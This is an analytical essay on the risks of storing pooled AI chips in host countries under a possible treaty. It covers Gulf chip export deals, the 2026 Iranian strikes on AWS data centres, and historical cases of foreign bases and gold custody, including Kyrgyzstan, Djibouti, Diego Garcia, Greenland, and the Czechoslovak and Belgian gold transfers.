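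Humain, Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips as part of a collaboration with Elon Musk's xAI, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah puts Humain's planned capacity at more than 6 gigawatts.

The first licences were much smaller than these plans. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. That November, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Each company could then have roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of a million-chip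 pool.

In July 2026 the United States went further and dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, its cloud business Core42, and American companies operating in the country such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). But G42 and Core42 will lose their approved status on 6 April 2027 unless the American export control agency extends it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The licence requirement would then return for both companies without any new decision by Washington.

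### What exists in late 2026

By early December 2026, G42's data centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings have room for about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that the company will soon deliver a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates.

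Humain runs chips from the American company AMD and plans to add up to 250 megawatts of capacity with AMD and the network company Cisco from 2027 (Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026)). Humain and DataVolt have also begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

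Humain's further expansion with Nvidia would add as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, starting in late 2026 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will get 50 of those megawatts. Much of the Gulf's new capacity is therefore for American users, who could run their work there without the host handing anything over.

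The fact that no one has seized these chips is only weak evidence that pooled chips would be safe under a treaty. The United States has about 14.5 million H100-equivalents at home, so seizing 200,000 in Abu Dhabi would give no decisive advantage today. But under a treaty that left everyone else with 16 H100s, whoever seized the same data centres could use them to repeat the largest known training run in about a month.

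### The attacks of March 2026

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said that "objects" had hit its data centres in the UAE and caused sparks and fire. About 60 of its services in the region went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain (W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*).

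Accounts of what damaged the third site, in Bahrain, differ. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Both could be true if defenders shot the drone down on its way to the data centre. But Iran had good reason to present an accidental hit as deliberate, so its claim is weak evidence that it targeted the site.

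The weapons were cheap compared with their targets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone that usually costs tens of thousands of dollars. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payment services failed along with other customers' systems.

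AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE. Bahrain had a second disruption later in March, after more drone activity nearby (Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026)). The last reported strike, in early April, disabled several zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

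By 30 April a ceasefire was in effect, but 37 AWS services in the UAE were still disrupted, and Amazon expected recovery to take several more months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still replacing the damaged infrastructure and gave no date for full service (Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026)).

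These were general cloud data centres rather than frontier AI clusters, and it is unclear how many AI chips Amazon lost, if any. But even if a chip survived, a half-year outage could take away about an eighth of the 3.9 years that a leading chip typically stays in use for frontier training.

The attacks also show the risk of relying on several sites in one small country to protect a pool. In Bahrain, the damage affected several availability zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Separate buildings protect well against a fire or a failed transformer, but much less against an enemy with enough drones to hit all of them.

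### Why American friends became Iranian targets

About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf, according to Help Net Security. The list also included Boeing and GE, which supply the American armed forces, and the software company Palantir. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and mapped its location, which was not public at the time. Two people told Reuters that the map was accurate and that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Iran did not carry out the threat, perhaps because of the ceasefire.

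Iran's reasoning had some basis. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, although the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. A data centre that serves both banks and an army is hard to keep out of a war. American companies had also put valuable property within Iran's range by placing data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, just across the Gulf, whereas Iran could not easily reach those in Virginia or Texas.

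Much of what made Washington trust the UAE with chips, such as its hosting of American troops, also made the country's data centres more attractive targets for Washington's enemies. American officials have since linked the chips to the war. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the export control agency cited the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for relaxing its rules in July. Iranian planners could reasonably conclude that chips in Abu Dhabi are part of a military alliance.

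A pool that belonged to both the United States and China would have some protection that Amazon lacked, because either country would destroy its own chips by attacking the pool. The pool would not have that protection against a country like Iran, which would have no chips in it and might be at war with one of the owners. A treaty could give more countries a share of the computing power, but a government fighting for survival would probably not care much about losing a small share.

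### Hardening the sites, and what war does to the economics

The UAE has been reviewing its plans since soon after the attacks began, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase at Abu Dhabi would go ahead with added protection, and the rest of the campus would probably be split into a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

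These changes make sense for the UAE but would complicate a treaty. Dispersal reverses consolidation and gives inspectors more sites to watch. Other governments would also find it much harder to disable a data centre inside a mountain if the host, or an army that captured it, began a forbidden training run. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones, particularly attacks on the power supply.

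War also weakens the UAE's main commercial advantage, the speed of its projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre and tested several wartime cases.

| Case | Delay | Added cost of construction, excluding computing equipment | War insurance per year | Result for the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | First of ten countries, 3.5% ahead of the United States |
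| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% behind the United States |
| Prolonged war | 12 months | 20% | 1% of capital cost | Sixth, 7.8% behind the United States |
| Delay alone | 18 months | None | None | Fourth |

The UAE does worse with a one-year delay plus insurance and higher building costs than with an 18-month delay alone. Insurance could also be more expensive than the table assumes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million insured, though they stress that good data on the war's effects is hard to find. An operator that insured its whole site at that price would pay five times the premium the table assumes for the prolonged case.

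The completion of the first two Abu Dhabi buildings by December looks more like the short case, but construction there had started before the war, so the dispersed sites will be a better test. Profits would matter less to a treaty pool than to a company, but the pool's members would still have to pay for the insurance or bear the risk themselves.

### What the host could do to its American partners

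The Gulf governments have leverage of their own. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry depended on foreign sites, their hosts could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a large host, or a group of hosts, to the oil exporters of OPEC. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power would probably be enough to do real harm if the host could credibly take it offline.

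The mildest step would be to freeze payments. The UAE has promised to invest in American data centres, and several leading AI developers rely on private capital, which has given Gulf investors an opportunity to fund them. Withholding money requires no troops or engineers, and a government can resume payment as soon as it gets what it wants. A freeze would put pressure on Washington but would not give the host any more chips.

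A host could also hedge by improving its AI ties with China. American law makes it difficult to do this by supplying hardware. According to Mondaq, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to the UAE. Computing time can be rented out without any chip changing hands, so stopping that depends more on the customer checks, which the UAE helps to run, and on the American operators noticing who is using the machines.

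Seizing the chips would be the most drastic step. Emirati police could take over a building in Abu Dhabi within hours. Moving the equipment would be harder than moving older H100 servers, because racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which many existing data centres lack. The obvious plan would therefore be to leave the chips in place and replace the operators.

### How much the supplier can cut off

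The standard reply is that stolen chips would not stay useful for long. The host would get no new chips, and it would need spare parts, software updates and trained staff that come largely from abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI models also need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a copy running on a seized machine would fall behind. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory compare the host to a country flying combat aircraft it cannot build, whose supplier can cut it off.

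Iran's air force is a good test of that comparison. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution, then withdrew its technicians and embargoed spare parts. Iran still flew F-14s throughout its 1980–1988 war with Iraq, partly by taking parts from some aircraft to repair others. The embargo made the fleet smaller and less reliable, but this took years.

A thief could finish a large training run before many of the stolen chips failed. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times. Even if each fault had permanently ruined a chip, which is unlikely, the cluster would have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year. At that rate, a thief with a million H100s would lose 1.5% of them in two months. That is long enough to repeat the largest known training run, even with the chips running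 at a tenth of their normal speed. Nvidia also said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, which would mean it could not switch them off.

Staff might be a tighter constraint than parts, since foreign engineers could walk out or sabotage the site. But the UAE has its own engineers, and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi trained the Falcon language models. A less experienced host would find foreign engineers harder to replace.

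The threat to withhold future chips deters seizure best early on. The UAE has finished buildings for 200 megawatts of a planned 5 gigawatts, so if it seized the chips now, it would risk the other 96% of the project to gain 4%. Once the campus is full, the UAE could seize more chips and would have fewer deliveries left to lose. A treaty that slowed or stopped chip production would weaken the threat further, because there would be few new chips to withhold.

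Only the United States has this leverage, as would also be the case at a Swiss site. Washington could use it to help stop a host from stealing the chips, but could use it just as effectively to get quiet access for itself. A host that depended on Nvidia for replacements would find that request hard to refuse, and China would have no similar means of pressure.

### Deciding which chips may go abroad

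Brookings argues that the United States should decide which assets and kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than allow or forbid foreign AI data centres as a whole. Its August 2026 paper sets out the questions, and Brookings plans to develop a framework for answering them over the following nine months. The questions cover the type of computing, the host's laws, security and strategic alignment, and who owns and operates the site. Brookings also wants to identify which weaknesses technical measures, contracts or diplomacy could fix.

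AI services respond faster when the chips are near their users, but training can happen almost anywhere, so there is less reason to train frontier models in a dangerous region than to run services there. Training sites also hold the model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and a rival that stole or sabotaged them could quickly reduce the American lead. Even an allied host may have laws that let it compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate.

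Brookings treats physical danger separately because an agreement with the UAE cannot bind Iran, so the host cannot remove the danger through negotiation.

A treaty pool would have to satisfy at least two owners, who would give opposite answers to some of these questions. For example, Washington would prefer a host closely aligned with the United States, while Beijing would see that alignment as a drawback. Sorting by type of work would also be difficult, because inspectors would have to keep checking that a site approved for answering customers' questions was not training models instead.

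## Kyrgyzstan, Djibouti and Diego Garcia: small states bargaining over foreign bases

The Gulf states have held large numbers of American AI chips for only about a year, but small states have hosted foreign military bases for decades. Kyrgyzstan took Russian money to evict an American air base, then let the Americans stay at a higher rent. Djibouti has kept its agreements with the rival armies it hosts, but it seized a container terminal from a foreign company that had no soldiers there. A chip host would probably reopen the terms or sell access before it tried anything more drastic, though it might well seize a site that nobody else was guarding.

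### Why some hosts keep their agreements

In *Base Politics*, the political scientist Alexander Cooley (2008) explains host governments' behavior mainly by their domestic politics. The book covers American bases in places including the Philippines, Spain, South Korea, Turkey, Japan, Italy and Central Asia. Cooley considers how much a host government depends on the base for money, protection or political standing, and whether the country's institutions make its promises credible, so that a new government will feel bound by what the old one signed.

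A dictator will keep the agreement only while he depends on the base. Uzbekistan evicted American forces in 2005, after Washington criticised its government for shooting protesters in Andijan. Countries that are becoming democracies are also unreliable, because politicians can win votes by attacking a deal that a dictator made. In 1991, five years after Ferdinand Marcos fell, the Philippine Senate rejected a new lease for the American naval base at Subic Bay by 12 votes to 11. Mature democracies seldom reopen agreements, even if they gain little from them. Cooley writes that deals with them carry "far fewer risks" (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Alex Cooley on Basing*).

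On this theory, a long-established democracy would make a better chip host than a rich autocracy like the UAE, however well the autocracy has behaved so far. But the theory was meant for a host dealing with one great power, and is less useful for predicting what happens when a second power makes a better offer.

### Manas: two bidders for one base

The United States opened an air base in December 2001 at Manas, the main airport of the Kyrgyz capital, Bishkek, to supply the war in Afghanistan. President Askar Akayev charged about $2 million a year in rent. Protesters overthrew him in 2005, and his successor, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, raised the rent to about $17 million.

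On 3 February 2009 Bakiyev announced in Moscow that the base would close. Russia had just offered him a $2 billion loan, a $150 million gift and the cancellation of a $180 million debt, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kyrgyzstan*. The Kyrgyz government's annual budget was about $1.1 billion (AsiaNews' *Kyrgyzstan to close US air base*). Parliament approved the closure by 78 votes to 1. Officials called the decision "final", and the government gave the Americans 180 days to leave.

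General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in the region, said the United States was then paying Kyrgyzstan $150 million a year, including $63 million connected with the base. The rent was about $17 million, so most of the $63 million must have been fees and other spending, although The Washington Times (2009) describes it as rent.

In June Bakiyev changed his mind and said the Americans could stay if they called the base a "transit centre" and paid $60 million a year in rent, 3.5 times as much as before, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Bakiyev's About-Face on Manas Angers Russia*. The Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* adds that Washington pledged $51 million for economic development, counter-narcotics and counter-terrorism. By then Russia had handed over the gift and $300 million of the loan, so Bakiyev had collected from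 both sides. Russia withheld the remaining $1.7 billion, which was for a hydropower plant.

On 1 April 2010 Russia imposed a punitive tax on fuel exports to Kyrgyzstan, and a week later violent protests brought down President Bakiyev's government, as Tynan reports. Kyrgyz people were also angry about corruption and higher energy prices, so the tax was at most part of the cause. The episode still suggests that cheating a powerful neighbour is dangerous, which might deter a chip host from selling the same promise twice.

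Russia's mistake was to pay before the Americans had left. A patron that wanted chips could avoid this by paying for computing time by the hour and stopping payment as soon as the host cut off its access. It could also afford to offer far more than Russia did. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 would earn close to $2 billion a month at market prices, so Russia's entire package was worth little more than one month of that revenue.

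### The fuel contracts

Two linked companies, Red Star and Mina Corporation, supplied the base's jet fuel under contracts worth nearly $2 billion, according to Huffington Post's *Can't Anyone at the Defense Department Do Oversight?*. That is more than 30 years of rent at the 2009 rate.

Many Kyrgyz, including Roza Otunbayeva, who led the country after Bakiyev, believed that their presidents' families were taking a share, according to a former congressional investigator writing in Just Security. Her government's chief of staff told The Nation that the companies were an indirect way for the Pentagon to bribe the ruling families (Type Investigations, 2010). The New Republic's *How the US Could Have Avoided a P.R. Crisis in Kyrgyzstan* repeats an allegation by Kyrgyz officials that Bakiyev's son Maksim skimmed up to $8 million a month. That would be up to $96 million a year, compared with the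 $60 million the state received in rent.

Congressional staff investigated for more than eight months and reviewed 250,000 pages of documents. Their report, the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs' *Mystery at Manas* (2010), found no evidence of corrupt ties between the two companies and the ruling families. According to PONARS Eurasia, it did describe a scheme involving former Kyrgyz officials to evade a Russian ban on selling fuel for military use. The case against the Bakiyevs is therefore unproven. The evidence against the Akayevs is stronger, because journalists traced fuel subcontracts to companies that Akayev's son and son-in-law reportedly owned.

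A chip site would create the same temptation through its electricity bill. A pool of a million H100s would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $600 million at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A president whose relatives owned the power company would want to keep the site, but the next president might want to close it because those relatives had profited from it. Open bidding and published contracts would reduce this risk, though an autocratic host might refuse both.

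Bakiyev's successors behaved better than Cooley's theory predicts for a democratizing country. They brought a state-owned company into the fuel business but kept the base. President Almazbek Atambayev, elected in 2011, promised to let the lease run out, and in 2012 Russia agreed to cancel almost $500 million of Kyrgyz debt. The Kyrgyz parliament voted in 2013 to close the base, and the Americans had a year's notice. They handed it over in June 2014, when the war they needed it for was winding down.

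Kyrgyzstan never tried to keep the American aircraft. They could fly away, and about 1,000 American personnel were there to guard them. Chips would be much easier for a host to keep, since moving a million H100s would take about 800 lorries on the host's roads.

### Djibouti: many tenants and one seizure

Djibouti, a country of about a million people, lies on the strait between the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, on the shipping route to the Suez Canal. It rents land to several foreign armies, including those of the United States and China.

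| Tenant | Base opened | Reported annual rent |
|---|---|---|
| France | Before independence in 1977 | €85 million under a 2024 agreement, up from €30 million |
| United States | 2002 | $63 million under a 2014 lease |
| Japan | 2011 | About $30 million |
| China | 2017 | About $20 million |

The Japanese and Chinese figures come from press reports and are less certain. Italy also has a small base. The four rents in the table total about $200 million a year, roughly 5% of Djibouti's economy.

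The rival powers in Djibouti tolerate each other because none of them wants to leave the Bab el-Mandeb strait to the others. The Chinese base is about ten kilometres from the American one, Camp Lemonnier. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel of pointing lasers at its aircraft and injuring two airmen. China denied this, and both countries kept their bases.

Djibouti is one of the few countries that host both American and Chinese forces. A similar arrangement for chips would have each country guard its own building on Djibouti's land. Djibouti would then struggle to seize anything, but each owner could break the treaty inside its own compound, much as it could at home. Its rival's troops would be a few kilometres away, which is close to Plan A's idea of building within the other side's reach.

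Djibouti treated a commercial tenant very differently. DP World, a port operator owned by the Dubai government, ran the Doraleh container terminal under a concession from 2006 and owned a third of the company that held it. Djibouti first tried to cancel the concession through arbitration, alleging bribery, and lost in February 2017. That November it passed a law allowing the government to reopen contracts for strategic infrastructure. On 22 February 2018 the president ended the concession by decree, and the state took over the terminal.

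DP World then won a series of cases at the London Court of International Arbitration. In 2018 a tribunal found the concession still valid. In 2019 another ordered Djibouti to pay $148 million in unpaid royalties and $385 million plus interest for breaching the terminal's exclusive rights by developing a new port with a Chinese company. In January 2020 a tribunal ordered Djibouti to restore the concession. Djibouti neither returned the terminal nor paid. In 2025 DP World lost a separate $682 million claim against Djibouti's port company, but maintained that the earlier awards against the government still stood.

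The terminal kept working without DP World. A state company took it over with the local workforce, and the World Bank ranked Djibouti as Africa's most efficient container port in 2020. Customers stayed because most of the cargo was going to or from Ethiopia, which is landlocked and had few alternatives.

Cooley's idea of dependence explains both decisions fairly well. President Ismail Omar Guelleh, who took office in 1999, needed the rent that foreign armies paid and could not have replaced it by taking over their bases, but he did not need DP World to run the terminal. The theory also implies that the base agreements are more fragile than they look, because one president has overseen nearly all of them and nobody knows whether the next will feel bound by them.

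A chip site run by a foreign company, with local staff and police at the gate, would resemble the terminal more than the bases. The first arbitration ruling came about five months after the terminal was seized, and a similar delay would be far too long to stop a thief from using the chips. Arbitration might eventually compensate the owners, but only if the host chose to pay.

### The Diego Garcia treaty

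Diego Garcia is the largest of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean and has a joint British and American base with about 2,500 personnel, most of them American. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius, then its colony, in 1965 and evicted as many as 2,000 people to make room for the base, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain* (2026). The International Court of Justice advised in 2019 that Britain should give up the islands as soon as possible.

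Under a treaty signed on 22 May 2025, Mauritius would become sovereign over all the islands, while Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years. The text, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2025), sets out these payments:

| Payment | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | £165 million | Years 1 to 3 |
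| Annual payment | £120 million | Years 4 to 13 |
| Annual payment | Rises with inflation | From year 14 |
| Development grants | £45 million a year | 25 years, starting after the third anniversary |
| Trust fund for the evicted islanders and their descendants | £40 million | Once, after the first anniversary |

The development grants begin when the annual payment falls by the same amount, so Mauritius would receive £165 million a year until year 13, excluding the trust fund. The UK Government puts the average cost at £101 million a year, which is lower than any of the annual payments because it is adjusted for inflation. The UK Government values all the payments at £3.4 billion today, or about $4.6 billion according to the Library of Congress (2025).

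Because Britain is spreading its payments over a century, Mauritius has a reason each year to keep the agreement. Russia had much less hold over Bakiyev after paying him $450 million in a few months. A chip treaty could copy the British approach, but the payments would have to compete with what the chips could earn. The formal calculation of a host's choice depends heavily on that comparison.

Most of the treaty's safeguards are meant to keep other powers away. Britain would control entry, communications and the use of weapons on Diego Garcia and within 12 nautical miles of it. It would have to tell Mauritius about any attack launched from the base, but would not need permission. Elsewhere in the archipelago, the two governments would have to agree before another country's security forces could be present, except in some emergencies. They would also decide jointly on any structure or sensor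 between 12 and 24 nautical miles from Diego Garcia.

Farther out, Mauritius would have to carry out a security review before approving any maritime installation and before any building on the other islands. If Britain objected and Mauritius still wanted to go ahead, a joint commission would decide. Both sides would have to agree to its decisions, so Britain would effectively have a veto. The United States could send a representative and raise issues but would have no vote.

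Mauritius could end the treaty only if Britain failed to pay, attacked or threatened to attack it, or allowed an attack on it from the base. Even then, Britain could take the question to arbitration. At least on paper, these terms prevent the kind of renegotiation Bakiyev managed in 2009, because Mauritius could not cancel simply to get a better price. It probably matters more that Britain and the United States already hold the island and Mauritius has no means of removing them.

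The treaty was still not in force in early December 2026. The Trump administration welcomed it at first, but in January 2026 Trump called the transfer "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". The British legislation ran out of time in May, and in September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain "can't go ahead without American support". On 5 November the British and Mauritian prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, promised a joint plan by the end of the year (allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026)). Mauritius insists on taking part in any talks about the base, according to Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*.

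The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to disputes with Britain over Greenland and Iran. Britain had at first refused to let American bombers use Diego Garcia against Iran, then allowed them to attack missile sites for limited defensive purposes. Washington seems to have respected the refusal, even though most of the people on the island were American and Britain could hardly have stopped them by force. That is mildly encouraging for a chip treaty, but Britain is a nuclear-armed ally that the United States needs elsewhere, and a small chip host would have much less influence.

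Cooley's theory fits Mauritius well, an established democracy that has stood by the treaty since signing it. A change of government and disputes over money prolonged the negotiations, but both came before the signing. The theory mainly concerns the host's reliability, but here the great power using the base changed its mind. Mauritius has lost the most from the delay, since it has neither the islands nor the money, while the base operates as before.

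### Greenland: when the tenant wants the territory

A great power may decide that its existing base agreement is not enough, as the United States did in Greenland. It already had broad rights there under a 1951 agreement with Denmark, which governs Greenland's defence. During the Cold War it kept 17 installations and more than 10,000 personnel on the island. Only Pituffik Space Base remains, with about 150 American military personnel (Barsoe and Jeppesen, 2026, *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky*). The Americans had left the other sites voluntarily and could probably have negotiated a return.

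President Trump nevertheless demanded Greenland itself, arguing that Denmark could not protect it from Russia and China. In 2025 he refused to rule out military or economic pressure. In early 2026 he threatened European allies with tariffs that would last until the United States controlled the island (Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*). Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen warned that an American takeover would end NATO.

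Kyrgyzstan could respond to American or Russian pressure by turning to the other side. Denmark could not plausibly do this, because inviting Russia or China to Greenland would have seemed to prove Trump right. Instead, it sent more of its own troops and relied on its European allies, who joined exercises on the island and offered money. This may have helped make a seizure politically harder, though no one can know whether Trump would have attempted one.

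The three governments signed a new agreement on 22 September 2026. Its text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand Pituffik and set up bases at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. Either side may propose other sites, but both must agree on the details. If officials cannot agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

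According to *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026), the agreement has no expiry date, and all parties must consent to any change. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take over the existing defence obligations. No country outside NATO may build a military facility there unless all three governments consent. The United States also gets a say over sensitive foreign investments.

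Greenland's parliament approved the deal on 3 November and Denmark's on 19 November. The Danish foreign minister said the deal removed all uncertainty but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding (Bryant, 2026, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*). At the signing, Trump did not answer questions about whether he had ruled out acquiring the island (ABC News, 2026, *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions*).

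Denmark kept its territory, but the United States gained permanent rights by threatening an ally that had honoured its base agreement for 75 years. Honouring an agreement would not necessarily protect a chip host either, particularly if its main protector came to see the pool as essential to its own security.

The investment clause would also make Greenland a difficult place for shared chips, despite its cold climate and small population. The agreement counts critical infrastructure as a sensitive sector, which would almost certainly include a large chip pool. China would therefore have to accept an American say over its investment before construction began.

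## Gold and reserves held for others: custodians under pressure

A chip host would be a custodian, a state or institution that holds an asset belonging to others. Armies guard the equipment they keep at bases abroad, but a country that stores gold or financial reserves abroad usually has none of its own people at the vault. In March 1939 two international banks let Germany take Czechoslovak gold because their rules required them to obey the order to transfer it. In 1940 France gave up Belgian gold under German pressure. Belgium has so far kept its EU partners from lending out the Russian reserves held in Brussels, mainly because it feared having to repay Russia alone.

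### The Czechoslovak gold in London

Czechoslovakia had 96.6 tonnes of gold before the war, according to the Czech National Bank's *The CNB’s gold*. Its central bank moved most of this abroad, and only about six tonnes were still in the country when German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Part of the rest was in London, where the Bank of England stored the bars for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which held them for the Czechoslovak central bank. The BIS is a Basel-based bank for central banks, founded by several governments in 1930 to handle German reparations.

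Radio Prague International's *Return of the golden treasure* reports that a German envoy threatened to shoot bank staff who refused to cooperate. On 18 March the bank's general director, František Peroutka, and the head of its foreign currency department, Josef Malík, signed a letter asking the BIS to transfer the gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The order covered 1,845 bars weighing 23.1 tonnes, according to Michálek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak monetary gold* (2017). Malík later escaped to Paris and told the BIS in October that both men had acted under pressure.

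The BIS accepted the order, which came from the right officials in the proper form. On 21 March it asked the Bank of England to move about £5.6 million of gold from its account No. 2 to its account No. 17. According to an internal Bank of England history, the Bank was "fairly sure" that No. 2 was Czechoslovak and believed No. 17 was German, but considered this none of its business. It made the transfer the same day. By the end of the month the Reichsbank had disposed of all the gold, about £4 million of it to the Belgian and Dutch central banks and the rest on the London market.

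The Reichsbank could benefit from these bars without shipping them to Berlin. The BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* (1997) describes "location swaps", in which two owners trade gold they hold in different cities. The BIS gave almost 34 tonnes in such swaps in March 1939, nearly half its total for the 15 months before the war.

According to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, told parliament on 16 March that he had asked the Bank of England to make no exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold without consulting the government. But the Bank's customer was legally the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and treaty protocols of 1930 and 1936 made BIS assets immune from interference. In June, Simon said these protocols barred the government from stopping such a transfer, even by passing a law.

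The governor of the Bank of France proposed a joint protest to the president of the BIS, but the gold had changed hands by the time the proposal reached the Bank of England's committee on 22 March. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England and a director of the BIS, declined to join anyway. He thought directors would endanger the future of the BIS if they put political pressure on its president. When Simon asked him in May whether the Bank still held the gold, Norman replied only that the Bank did not know which BIS gold belonged to customers.

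Norman argued reasonably that a bank can hardly serve governments that distrust each other if any of them can block its payments for political reasons. Simon similarly warned that London would not long remain the world's banking centre if banks disobeyed their customers' orders. But the rightful owner had given this order at gunpoint, so obeying it helped the thief. The immunity also proved less absolute than Simon had claimed. In September 1939, once Britain was at war, his Treasury told the Bank not to carry out any BIS order that seemed likely to benefit the enemy. Norman pointed out that the government had never publicly questioned the immunity.

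According to a press article republished by CIBUK, the Germans made the Czechoslovak bank sign a second order, giving up almost 27 tonnes of gold that it held in its own name at the Bank of England. British restrictions covered that ordinary account, and the gold stayed in London, while the gold with special international protection was lost.

A chip treaty could repeat this mistake if it gave the site complete immunity from outside interference and left its managers to obey any order with the right signatures. It would be safer to suspend a government's authority over the chips automatically if foreign troops occupied its capital. The United States did something similar in April 1940, when it froze Danish and Norwegian assets the day after Germany invaded both countries.

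### Belgium's gold in French hands

Belgium had about 600 tonnes of gold before the Second World War and spread it among friendly countries. About 200 tonnes went to Britain and another 200 to the United States and Canada. In late 1939 and early 1940 Belgium entrusted most of the rest to France's central bank. The National Bank of Belgium's *Belgian gold in the hands of foreigners* puts this last shipment at 198 tonnes in 4,944 chests, which the French stored in Bordeaux and nearby Libourne.

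As German troops advanced through France in June 1940, the French navy loaded the chests of Belgian gold onto the cruiser *Victor Schoelcher* at Lorient. Belgium expected the ship to go to the United States, but it went to Dakar, in French West Africa. The colonial authorities feared a landing on the coast and moved the gold about 500 kilometres inland to Kayes, in what is now Mali. The Belgian central bank's representative in London sent the Banque de France a notice of default, which had no immediate effect.

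By then France had signed an armistice, and Germany occupied more than half the country. The Vichy government agreed to hand over the gold in a convention signed at Wiesbaden on 29 October 1940 (date from Van der Wee and Verbreyt, 2009, *A Small Nation in the Turmoil of the Second World War*). Pierre Laval, a leading Vichy minister, hoped that Germany would release French prisoners of war in return. The Banque de France complied reluctantly. France got little for its concession, since almost a million French prisoners were still in Germany near the end of the war.

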